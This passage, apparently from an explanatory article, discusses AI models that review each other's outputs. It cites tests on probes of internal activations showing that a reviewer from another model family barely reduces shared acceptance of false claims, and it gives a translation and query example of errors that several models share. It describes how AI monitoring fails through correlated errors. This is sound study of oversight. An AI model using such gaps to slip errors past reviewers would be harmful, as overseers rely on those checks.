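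Choosing a reviewer from another model family, a common remedy, achieved little in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. They used simple programs that read from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of program, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate reviewer usually helps more than a different one. If two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims, the same drop in correlation would reduce shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead would reduce them to 4.2%.

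These studies measured answers and verdicts, not how often two models make the same mistake in translation. A translator from another company should at least avoid errors peculiar to one system, such as a word that Google Translate confuses in both directions, but it will help less with errors that many models make. If the model that writes a query and the translator both take "customers who bought in 2025" to include people who later returned everything, the translator may describe the query with that same phrase, and a third model that reads the phrase the same way will approve it.
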